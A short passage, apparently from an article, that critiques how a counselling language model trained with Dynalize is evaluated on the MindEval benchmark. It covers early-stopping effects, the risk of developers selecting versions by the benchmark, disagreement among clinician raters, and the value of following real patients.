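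The comparison also depends on when training stops. Late in training, Dynalize was 0.45 points ahead of the ordinary run overall. If the developer had stopped the ordinary run at its best point, the lead would have been 0.15 points overall and 0.07 for clinical accuracy. But the developer needs a benchmark to find that point, and a developer who uses MindEval to choose which version to release is starting to optimise for MindEval as well.

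Using clinicians as judges would help, but clinicians don't always agree either. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' replies using the same criteria. A stronger test would be to follow real patients and measure how they were doing some weeks later. Until someone does this, the counselling results mainly show that the replies became less formulaic.
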